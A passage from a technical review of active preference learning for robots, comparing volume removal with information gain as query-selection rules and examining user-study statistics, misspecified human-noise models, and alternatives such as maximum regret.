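| Ease of choosing | Two-sample t-test | p < 0.005 | p < 0.005 | p < 0.005 |
| Number of pairs the person could not tell apart | Paired t-test | p < 0.05 | p < 0.005 | Not significant |
| Preference between the final motions | One-sample t-test | p < 0.05 | p < 0.05 | Not tested |

The second measure most directly tests the failure that the theory predicts. Volume removal showed participants several pairs that they could not tell apart, while information gain largely avoided such pairs. The difference was not significant on Fetch, possibly because the problem was smaller there or because 12 people were too few to detect it.

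People rated information gain's questions as easier on Fetch too, so indistinguishable pairs may explain only part of why people find volume removal's questions hard.

Bıyık and colleagues left Fetch out of the final comparison because its large action space meant that finding the best motion took too much computation. This is a significant gap, because Fetch was the only physical robot in the study. Participants' ratings show that information gain produced easier questions on Fetch, but there is no evidence from people that the robot learned a better reward.

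### Repeated ratings from the same people

The ease result has the smallest p-values across all three tasks, but its test is the least suitable. A two-sample t-test assumes that the ratings for one rule are independent of the ratings for the other, but the same people rated both. Each person also gave 15 ratings per rule, so the 225 ratings for each rule in Driver came from only 15 people.

Bıyık and colleagues do not say whether they tested the individual ratings or one average per person. They describe the results as averages over all queries and users, which suggests they tested individual ratings. If so, they treated 15 ratings from one person as if they came from 15 different people.

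A two-sample test could make the evidence look either weaker or stronger than it is. Some people give high ratings to everything. This raises the averages for volume removal and information gain equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged, but the test treats it as noise, which makes the evidence look weaker. People may also differ in how much easier they find information gain's questions. Someone who finds them much easier will say so 15 times, and the evidence can look stronger than it is because the test treats these answers as 15 separate pieces of evidence.

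Invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose ratings have a variance of 1 within each person, and people's general generosity also has a variance of 1. If everyone responds to the two rules the same way, the test makes the standard error about 41% too large. If each person's reaction to each rule adds a variance of only 0.2, the standard error is about 26% too small. A test that treated each person as one observation would then give a p-value of about 0.055 instead of a reported 0.005.

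A better analysis would subtract each person's average rating for volume removal from their average for information gain, then test the 15 differences. Bıyık and colleagues did something similar for indistinguishable pairs, counting the pairs for each person and using a paired test. The final comparison also has only one rating per person in each task, so repeated ratings don't affect it.

A small p-value also does not imply a large difference. With 225 independent ratings per rule, a gap of about 0.27 standard deviations would be enough for p < 0.005.

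The table contains eight tests, including the nonsignificant one on Fetch. With a simple correction for multiple testing, each would need p < 0.00625. The three ease results and the Tosser result for indistinguishable pairs meet that threshold, though the doubts about the ease test still apply. The other three significant results are reported only as p < 0.05, so they may not meet it.

Even so, the ease result is probably right. The effect has the same direction in all three tasks, the paired test supports it in two of them, and the theory predicts it. The main doubt is how precise the p-values are.

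### How the design affected the comparison

Ranking the features beforehand encouraged participants to answer consistently, as Bıyık and colleagues intended, but it also drew their attention to those features. A person who has just ranked lane position, speed, heading and distance to the other car will probably notice those four things and ignore a jerky brake, so problems with missing features were less likely to appear. The ranking probably helped the robot learn under both rules, so its effect on the difference between them is unclear.

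The user study required people to choose one of the two motions, which probably favoured information gain. In simulation, volume removal improved greatly when "About Equal" was an allowed answer. In the user study, people who couldn't tell two motions apart had to guess, and the robot treated the guess as an ordinary answer. A product could easily include an "About Equal" button, which might reduce the difference between the rules. Information gain still performed better in simulation when this answer was allowed, but the study did not test this on people.

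The user study also had no randomly chosen questions, so we can't tell whether people found information gain's questions easier than random ones or only easier than volume removal's. The simulated error counts suggest that the second explanation accounts for most of the difference.

Bıyık's thesis describes a later user study in a different setting, where 24 participants used Lunar Lander to teach two tasks. The robot learned significantly faster from questions chosen by information gain than from random ones. The result doesn't show whether participants found those questions easier.

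The wording of the final comparison may have favored information gain. Participants rated the statement "Trajectory A better aligns with my preferences than trajectory B", and in the published description, A is the motion from information gain. People tend to agree with survey statements, which would have raised the score for information gain if its motion was always A. Switching the labels for half of the participants would have removed this problem.

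The same comparison also can't show how accurate either learned reward was, because both motions could have been good or both bad. A more direct test would ask each participant some extra random questions and check which of the two learned rewards predicted the answers better. This would measure accuracy without needing the person's true weights, and it would have worked on Fetch without a search for the best motion.

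The researchers who proposed information gain for this task also designed and ran the comparison. They published their code, but their choices of tasks, features, query pool and answer format could affect the size of the difference.

### Earlier studies of volume removal

Two earlier user studies tested robots that used volume removal, and neither compared it with information gain.

In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues followed their driving simulations with a user study. The reward functions learned for the participants were similar, which is reassuring because most people want roughly the same things from a car. But this similarity also makes driving a weak test of personalisation, since a robot could do well by learning the average driver's preferences and asking each new person very little. The same concern applies to the Driver part of the 2019 user study.

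Palan and colleagues tested DemPref, which combines a demonstration with comparisons, on a physical Fetch robot. They recruited 15 participants (11 men and four women), six of whom had experience in robotics. The task was to bring the robot's hand as close as possible to a goal while avoiding a block and staying low over the table.

Each participant trained the robot in two ways. In one, they gave five demonstrations, and the robot learned from them by inverse reinforcement learning. In the other, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal. Palan and colleagues picked these numbers because they had given both methods similar accuracy with a simulated user. The first method's results depended on how well participants could steer the arm with a keyboard, and many struggled.

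The robot then learned to carry out the task in simulation under each reward. For each method, participants watched the physical robot make three attempts in a scene that differed from the training scene. They judged DemPref better at the task and preferred it for future use (p = 0.0201 for both). If each participant chose one system, the Wilcoxon test in its usual large-sample form gives this p-value when 12 of 15 people choose the same one.

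The robot trained only on demonstrations did surprisingly badly. In several cases it had learned to give too much weight to avoiding the block, and when the block was closer to the robot in the test scene, it did not try to reach the goal. Palan and colleagues think that better features and more varied training scenes would have helped, so the study doesn't show that demonstrations must fail in this way.

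Participants preferred DemPref but did not find it significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Several complained about the wait of about 45 seconds per question, which adds up to more than 11 minutes over 15 questions. Information gain would not have shortened the wait much, because it takes a similar amount of computation.

This result doesn't contradict the ease ratings from the later study. Palan and colleagues asked whether it was easy to train the robot with the whole system, including the keyboard control and the waiting, while the 2019 study asked whether it was easy to choose between two motions.

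One DemPref participant said it was "tricky to understand/infer what the preferences were" and wanted the robot to explain which motion avoided collisions better. In 2019, Palan and colleagues took this as a reason to make questions easier to interpret. In the 2020 article, Bıyık and colleagues cite the same comment as a sign that volume removal can generate extremely difficult questions. Both readings are possible, but the comment comes from one person who never saw a question chosen by information gain. A person can also see a clear difference between two motions and still not know which feature the robot is asking about.

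In the DemPref study, Palan and colleagues trained the robot under each learned reward and let participants judge its behaviour. This took additional training in simulation, but the 2019 Fetch experiment could have used the same procedure to compare a reward learned by information gain with one learned by volume removal.

### Comparisons by other groups

A replication by another group would be stronger evidence than another study by the same group. The studies closest to such a replication use information gain but test something else.

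Callaghan (2023), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, describes INQUIRE, a system that can ask for a demonstration, a correction, a comparison, or a simple judgement of good or bad. It estimates the information gain of each possible request and picks the best. In four simulated tasks, INQUIRE learned more accurate rewards than two other methods, one that used a single type of feedback and one that followed a fixed pattern. Its advantage was largest when the robot had to ask again in a situation where it had already received feedback.

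These results support using information gain to choose between types of feedback. They provide little evidence about volume removal, because INQUIRE could also request kinds of feedback that the methods it was compared with could not. A fair test of the scoring rules would give both robots the same options and change only the scoring rule.

More recent papers often treat the choice between the two rules as settled. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) pairs each of its baseline methods with information gain, citing work by Bıyık and colleagues as evidence that information gain learns faster than volume removal and produces comparisons that are easier to answer. This is a reasonable way to choose a strong baseline, but it doesn't test the earlier finding again.

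Other papers also use information gain. Tung and colleagues chose it for CRED on theoretical grounds, because it directly measures the expected reduction in uncertainty. Zhou and Biyik used it for every method in their comparison of neural-network beliefs. *Designing Reward Functions Using Active Preference Learning for Reinforcement Learning* uses it for autonomous driving, to produce questions that are informative and easy to understand.

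*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also selects queries by mutual information. In its user study, participants answer ten questions for each of two tasks. The study varies the robot's starting belief and whether the robot explains the purpose of a question, so it can show whether those additions help. Because it doesn't vary how queries are selected, it can't show whether volume removal would have produced worse questions.

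None of these user studies or baseline comparisons retests volume removal against information gain with everything else held fixed, though an independent test may exist elsewhere. The number of papers that use information gain should not count as more evidence that it is better, since at least some of them use it because of the 2019 and 2020 results. The direct evidence from people still comes from one study with at most 27 participants.

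Repeating the comparison would not be difficult, because the APReL library includes both rules and works with any simulator that follows a standard interface. A new study could add randomly chosen questions and an "About Equal" button, and test volume removal with both the softmax and the shortcut curve.

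## Where information gain still chooses badly

Information gain beat volume removal in the published comparisons, but it may not suit every robot. Its scores are unreliable when the choice model is inaccurate. They also ignore the impression a question makes on the person, and they treat every bit of information about ω as equally useful. Researchers have found that each of these causes problems and have proposed fixes.

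### When people are noisier than the robot assumes

In query B, which splits four candidates evenly, the robot assumes that a person picks the option that scores higher under their weights 95% of the time. If the true figure is 60%, perhaps because the motions play too fast to judge, the robot has overestimated the rationality coefficient β by a factor of about seven.

Suppose the person's true weights are ω₁. If they pick the first option, which they do 60% of the time, the robot raises the combined probability of ω₁ and ω₂ from 50% to 95%, though such a noisy answer only justifies raising it to 60%. If they pick the second option, the robot assigns 95% probability to the half that excludes ω₁.

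One way to measure the damage is the robot's surprise, in bits, on learning which half is correct. This is 1 bit before the question, and the last column shows how much one answer reduces it on average.

| Accuracy the robot assumes | True accuracy | Gain the robot expects | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.714 | −0.773 |
| 60% | 95% | 0.029 | 0.234 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.029 | 0.029 |

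A robot that overestimates how reliably a person answers ends up worse informed than if it had never asked, while underestimating the person's reliability only slows its learning.

Asking more questions doesn't reliably fix this. If the overconfident robot asks ten different questions that split the candidates the same way, there is about a one-in-six chance that most of the answers point to the wrong half. The robot then gives that half a probability of at least 99.7%. With the correct noise level, it would give that half a probability of only 69% after a six-to-four majority.

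A robot that assumes the wrong noise level can also choose the wrong question. Suppose people answer query C, the three-to-one split, correctly 95% of the time, but query B only 60% of the time. A robot that assumes 95% for both scores B at 0.714 bits and C at 0.562, so it asks B, the harmful one. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) hypothesizes more generally that the more mistaken a model is, the more mistaken its choice of questions will be.

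The obvious fix is to measure β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated it in a calibration phase, where a person gives feedback according to a reward function the robot already knows. They used four known functions with five pieces of feedback each, then had the robot learn an unknown reward from five more. In simulated grid worlds, the fitted β led to much better rewards than a default of 1 when the feedback was very noisy, and it did about as well as the true β. They found the same asymmetry as in the table and recommend erring toward a low β when no good estimate is available.

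Their test on people had only seven participants, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. Fitting β improved learning from the demonstrations, which participants had to give through a deliberately slippery interface. It made little difference for comparisons, because participants answered those almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the robot could choose between the two kinds of feedback. The study therefore supports fitting β for a robot that mixes demonstrations with comparisons, but provides little evidence about one that only asks for comparisons.

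Some errors don't fit any value of β. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) calls a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters can reproduce the true behaviour, and warns that the resulting belief can be biased or unreliable. For example, in a grid world from Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021), a person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes softmax noise concludes that the far reward can't be much better. In their simulations, using the wrong model of the person did far more harm than the irrationality itself.

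Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β helped with simulated people who were short-sighted, though often much less than a correct model of the bias would have. It didn't help with those who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen.

### When the person looks at only some of the features

The choice model assumes that people weigh every feature that differs between two motions. In the cautious rider's earlier pair, with ψ = (−2, −1, 0, −3), the safer motion strays from its lane, and the model gives an 80% probability that the rider picks it.

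If the rider watches only the lane markings, only the first entry of ψ counts. The reward gap becomes −1.0 instead of 1.4, so the rider picks the other motion 73% of the time. The robot treats that answer as a judgement of all the features, so its belief moves roughly in the direction of −ψ, or (2, 1, 0, 3). The closeness weight changes most, and the robot infers that the rider minds closeness less than it had estimated, although the rider never considered closeness.

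In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu replace the single β with a separate value for each feature in each query. The reward gap becomes

β₁ω₁ψ₁ + β₂ω₂ψ₂ + … + β_dω_dψ_d

where the subscripts now number the d features. A value of zero removes a feature from the choice model, as if the two motions did not differ in it.

The robot tells the person which features to focus on and assumes that they comply, without observing where they look. It sets β to a fixed positive value for those features and to zero for the rest. When it gives no such explanation, it uses the same β for every feature.

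The robot uses earlier demonstrations to decide what to mention. It separates the features that the demonstrator controlled consistently from those they neglected, and asks a language model which features are irrelevant to the task. It then sets its starting belief by keeping what the demonstrations showed about the well-controlled features, starting afresh on the neglected ones, and assuming that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Information gain then favours questions about the neglected features, because most of the uncertainty is about them.

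Merker and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm carrying either a coffee cup or a kitchen utensil, with one or two neglected features. They scored each robot by the true reward of the 20 test motions it ranked highest. The corrected starting belief raised this score by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, across 20 set-ups, compared with ordinary information gain starting from the same demonstrations.

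The explanations had mixed results in simulation. With one neglected feature, they helped at first, but the score later declined. Answers about one feature can't show how to balance it against the others. As these answers accumulate, the weight on that feature grows, and the length limit on ω forces the other weights to shrink. If one weight reaches 0.9, for example, the others together can have a length of at most 0.44.

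Twelve people then tried the coffee task with and without each component. After ten questions, the corrected belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and using both improved it further. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and lowered reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

These results come from favourable conditions, because the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. The study also stopped at ten questions, which may be too few to reveal a later decline. Participants didn't significantly prefer having explanations, and one liked balancing the features without help. Anyone who does that is ignoring the instruction, so the robot's zeros are wrong for them. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the list of features as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this.

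The learned rewards were also tested on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen. When the demonstrations had neglected the distance to a cat, the knife still passed closer to the cat after ten questions with ordinary information gain than with the corrected belief.

### What the questions suggest about the robot

People also learn about the robot from its questions. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot putting away dishes that has learned where to stack them but not how high to carry them. Information gain can lead the robot to ask a person to compare a low motion that stacks the dishes with a high motion that doesn't. The answer reveals the preferred height, but a person watching may think the robot still hasn't learned where to stack the dishes.

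Information gain doesn't prevent this. Once the robot knows the stacking weight, a difference in stacking shifts the reward gap by the same amount for every candidate ω. This shift adds no information of its own, but it doesn't reduce the variation between candidates either.

Habibian and colleagues add a second term to the objective:

score = I(ω; q | Q) + λ b_H(z*)

Here z* summarises what the robot has learned. The robot plans the best motion for each sampled ω and records the mean and standard deviation of every feature across those motions. A small standard deviation means that the robot has settled on a value for that feature. b_H(z*) is the probability that the person would assign to this summary after seeing the last few questions, and λ sets the weight of that probability in the score. When λ is 0, the score is plain information gain. Habibian and colleagues recommend starting with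 λ = 1.

They predict what the person will think by assuming that people expect a question to resemble what the robot has learned. The likelihood of a question falls as exp(−D²), where D is the distance between z* and the means and standard deviations of the motions shown. Suppose the dish robot has settled on a stacking error of 0, while its preferred height has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If it shows two motions with heights of 0.2 and 0.8 and stacks correctly in both, the question matches z* exactly and exp(−D²) is 1. If the second motion has a stacking error of 1 instead, exp(−D²) falls to 0.61.

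An online survey of 50 people supported the idea that people can tell what a robot knows from the questions it asks. After watching questions chosen only to reveal this, participants correctly judged which preferences the robot was unsure about (p < 0.001).

Two studies with a physical Fetch arm then compared the combined objective with information gain. In the first, ten people taught the robot three tasks with eight questions each. They rated the combined objective's questions as easier, more revealing and more focused (p < 0.01 for each), but their ratings of the final behaviour did not differ significantly (p = 0.233). These p-values need the same caution as the 2019 ease ratings, because the tests have 78 degrees of freedom, whereas averaging each person's ratings for each method would give nine.

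The second study, with ten new participants, tested whether people could tell what the robot had learned. In one task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 questions chosen by information gain, participants were unsure whether the robot had learned any of the three preferences. With the combined objective, they correctly identified the cup preference as the one it hadn't learned.

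In the other task, participants could stop teaching and deploy the robot whenever they thought it was ready. It was typically ready after two to four questions. With information gain, participants kept going until the limit of 12, apparently because they couldn't tell that the robot was ready. With the combined objective, they stopped after about six.

The repair shows the person what the robot believes, which may be wrong. If the robot is confidently mistaken about stacking, both motions will put the dishes in the wrong place. The person can see the error but can't correct it by picking either motion.

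*Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) observes that existing methods produce motions that don't appear to reflect the person's preferences, even after repeated interactions. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, 2026) illustrates that information gain spreads its options at right angles to the current estimate of ω. The person can easily tell these options apart, but the robot expects none of them to earn a high reward.

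CMA-ES-IG combines information gain with an evolutionary search that samples new motions near those the person has ranked highly. In the 2024 paper, participants taught a robot arm to hand over objects and another robot to make expressive gestures. They found CMA-ES-IG more intuitive and easier to use than earlier methods for both tasks.

### Information that doesn't change the robot's behaviour

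Different weights can lead to the same best motion. Suppose a kitchen arm has only three possible motions, described by speed and height above the table, and there are three equally likely candidates for the weights ω. The table below gives the reward of each motion under each candidate.

| Motion | (Speed, height) | ω₁ = (0.96, 0.28) | ω₂ = (0.28, 0.96) | ω₃ = (0.60, −0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
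| Fast and low | (1, 0) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Fast and high | (0.9, 0.9) | 1.12 | 1.12 | −0.18 |
| Slow and high | (0, 1) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.80 |

ω₁ and ω₂ have an alignment of only 0.54, but both favour the fast, high motion. A robot that has ruled out ω₃ therefore knows what to do, although it is still missing one bit about the weights.

If people answer perfectly, comparing "fast and low" with "slow and high" and comparing "fast and low" with "fast and high" each give 0.918 bits, so information gain doesn't favor either one. But if the person picks "fast and low" in the first comparison, ω₁ and ω₃ both remain possible, and the best motion is different for each. Either answer to the second comparison determines which motion the robot should carry out.

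Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, choose questions by the cost of a mistake. Let R(ω, ω′) be the reward that a person with weights ω loses if the robot carries out the best motion for ω′. The robot looks for the pair of candidates that maximises

b(ω) b(ω′) [R(ω, ω′) + R(ω′, ω)]

where b is the belief, and shows the best motion for each. (Wilde and colleagues measure regret as a ratio of costs, while later papers use this difference.) In the example, confusing ω₁ with ω₂ costs nothing. Confusing ω₂ with ω₃ costs 1.62 in total, the most of any pair, so the robot compares "fast and high" with "fast and low".

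Bıyık notes that scoring with this rule takes less computation because it doesn't need a sum over possible answers. But the rule requires finding the best motion for every sampled ω, which is difficult for a robot like the Fetch arm.

Wilde and colleagues compared the rule with information gain over ten questions, using 200 simulated runs for each of three tasks. They measured *path error*, which is how much worse the learned motion is than the best possible motion, judged by the person's own standards.

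| Task | Path error | Correct answers, maximum regret | Correct answers, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, four features | About equal, though information gain learned better weights | 94% | 84% |
| Driver with extra features | Maximum regret close to 0 by question 8; information gain still at a median of about 0.05 after 10 | 96% | 92% |
| Mobile robot, 19 features | Maximum regret close to 0 in nearly all runs after 5; information gain still at a mean of about 0.15 after 8 | 99% | 99% |

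The advantage grew with the number of features, as one would expect if adding features adds weights that don't affect which motion is best. The questions also tended to be easier, because the rule compares motions that would be bad to confuse, and these have very different rewards. Wilde and colleagues did not test the rule on people.

Maximum regret is suited to finding one best motion. A robot may instead need to rank many motions or predict future choices. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer supply a function f(ω, ω′) that measures how well two rewards agree in whatever way matters. The robot then picks the query with the highest

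Σ_q E[P(q | Q, ω) P(q | Q, ω′) f(ω, ω′)] / p̄_q

where ω and ω′ are independent draws from the current belief. The score is the agreement that the robot expects between two draws from its belief after the answer. Information gain is a special case, in which f is the logarithm of the updated probability of ω.

In the kitchen example, let f be 1 if two candidates share a best motion and 0 if they don't. Comparing "fast and low" with "slow and high" scores 0.67, while comparing "fast and low" with "fast and high" scores 1, the maximum. The new rule breaks the tie by choosing the second question, which settles the robot's behaviour.

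The score takes a lot of computation because it runs over pairs of samples. With 1,000 sample weights, each query involves a million pairs, so scanning a pool of 500,000 two-option queries would take about 10¹² evaluations.

### When the robot has to work somewhere new

Suppose the kitchen arm moves to a house where a shelf blocks the fast, high motion. A person with weights ω₁ now wants the fast, low motion, and one with ω₂ wants the slow, high one. To choose between these motions, the robot needs the bit that made no difference in the first kitchen.

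This is the best argument for learning ω itself. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes it precise for rewards that assign a value to every state. Infinitely many such rewards can explain the behaviour seen in one task, but two of them lead to the same best behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. So a robot that may be given any task can't safely ignore a difference between rewards just because it doesn't affect the current one.

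Most robots don't have to handle every situation, and a designer who knows where a robot will be used can build that into f. Ellis and colleagues tested this by learning a reward in one setting and scoring it in another. In one experiment, a robot learned where to hold a spoon for a patient by asking about the motions of one arm, then applied the reward to a different arm. In another, a system learned to judge writing on a Reddit forum about pets, then judged posts about philosophy. Their rule beat information gain in both experiments and in a third with artificial data. All the answers were simulated, and in each test f included examples from the new setting or otherwise measured agreement there.

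If the new setting is unknown, it matters how precisely the robot can learn ω. Wilde and colleagues generated 200 imperfect estimates for each of 40 simulated drivers and tested them in five new traffic scenes. When the alignment was above about 0.98, the robot found the best path in every scene. Below that, alignment predicted performance poorly. The error in the weights had a correlation of only 0.28 with path error in the new scenes, while path error in the original scene had a correlation of 0.92.

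The new scenes differed only in where the other car started, which favours path error. With the mobile robot, neither measure predicted performance on new routes, because each feature described a particular area and one route revealed little about the areas it missed. No scoring rule can extract that information from a single route, so the robot has to ask about other routes, as CRED does by changing the scene.
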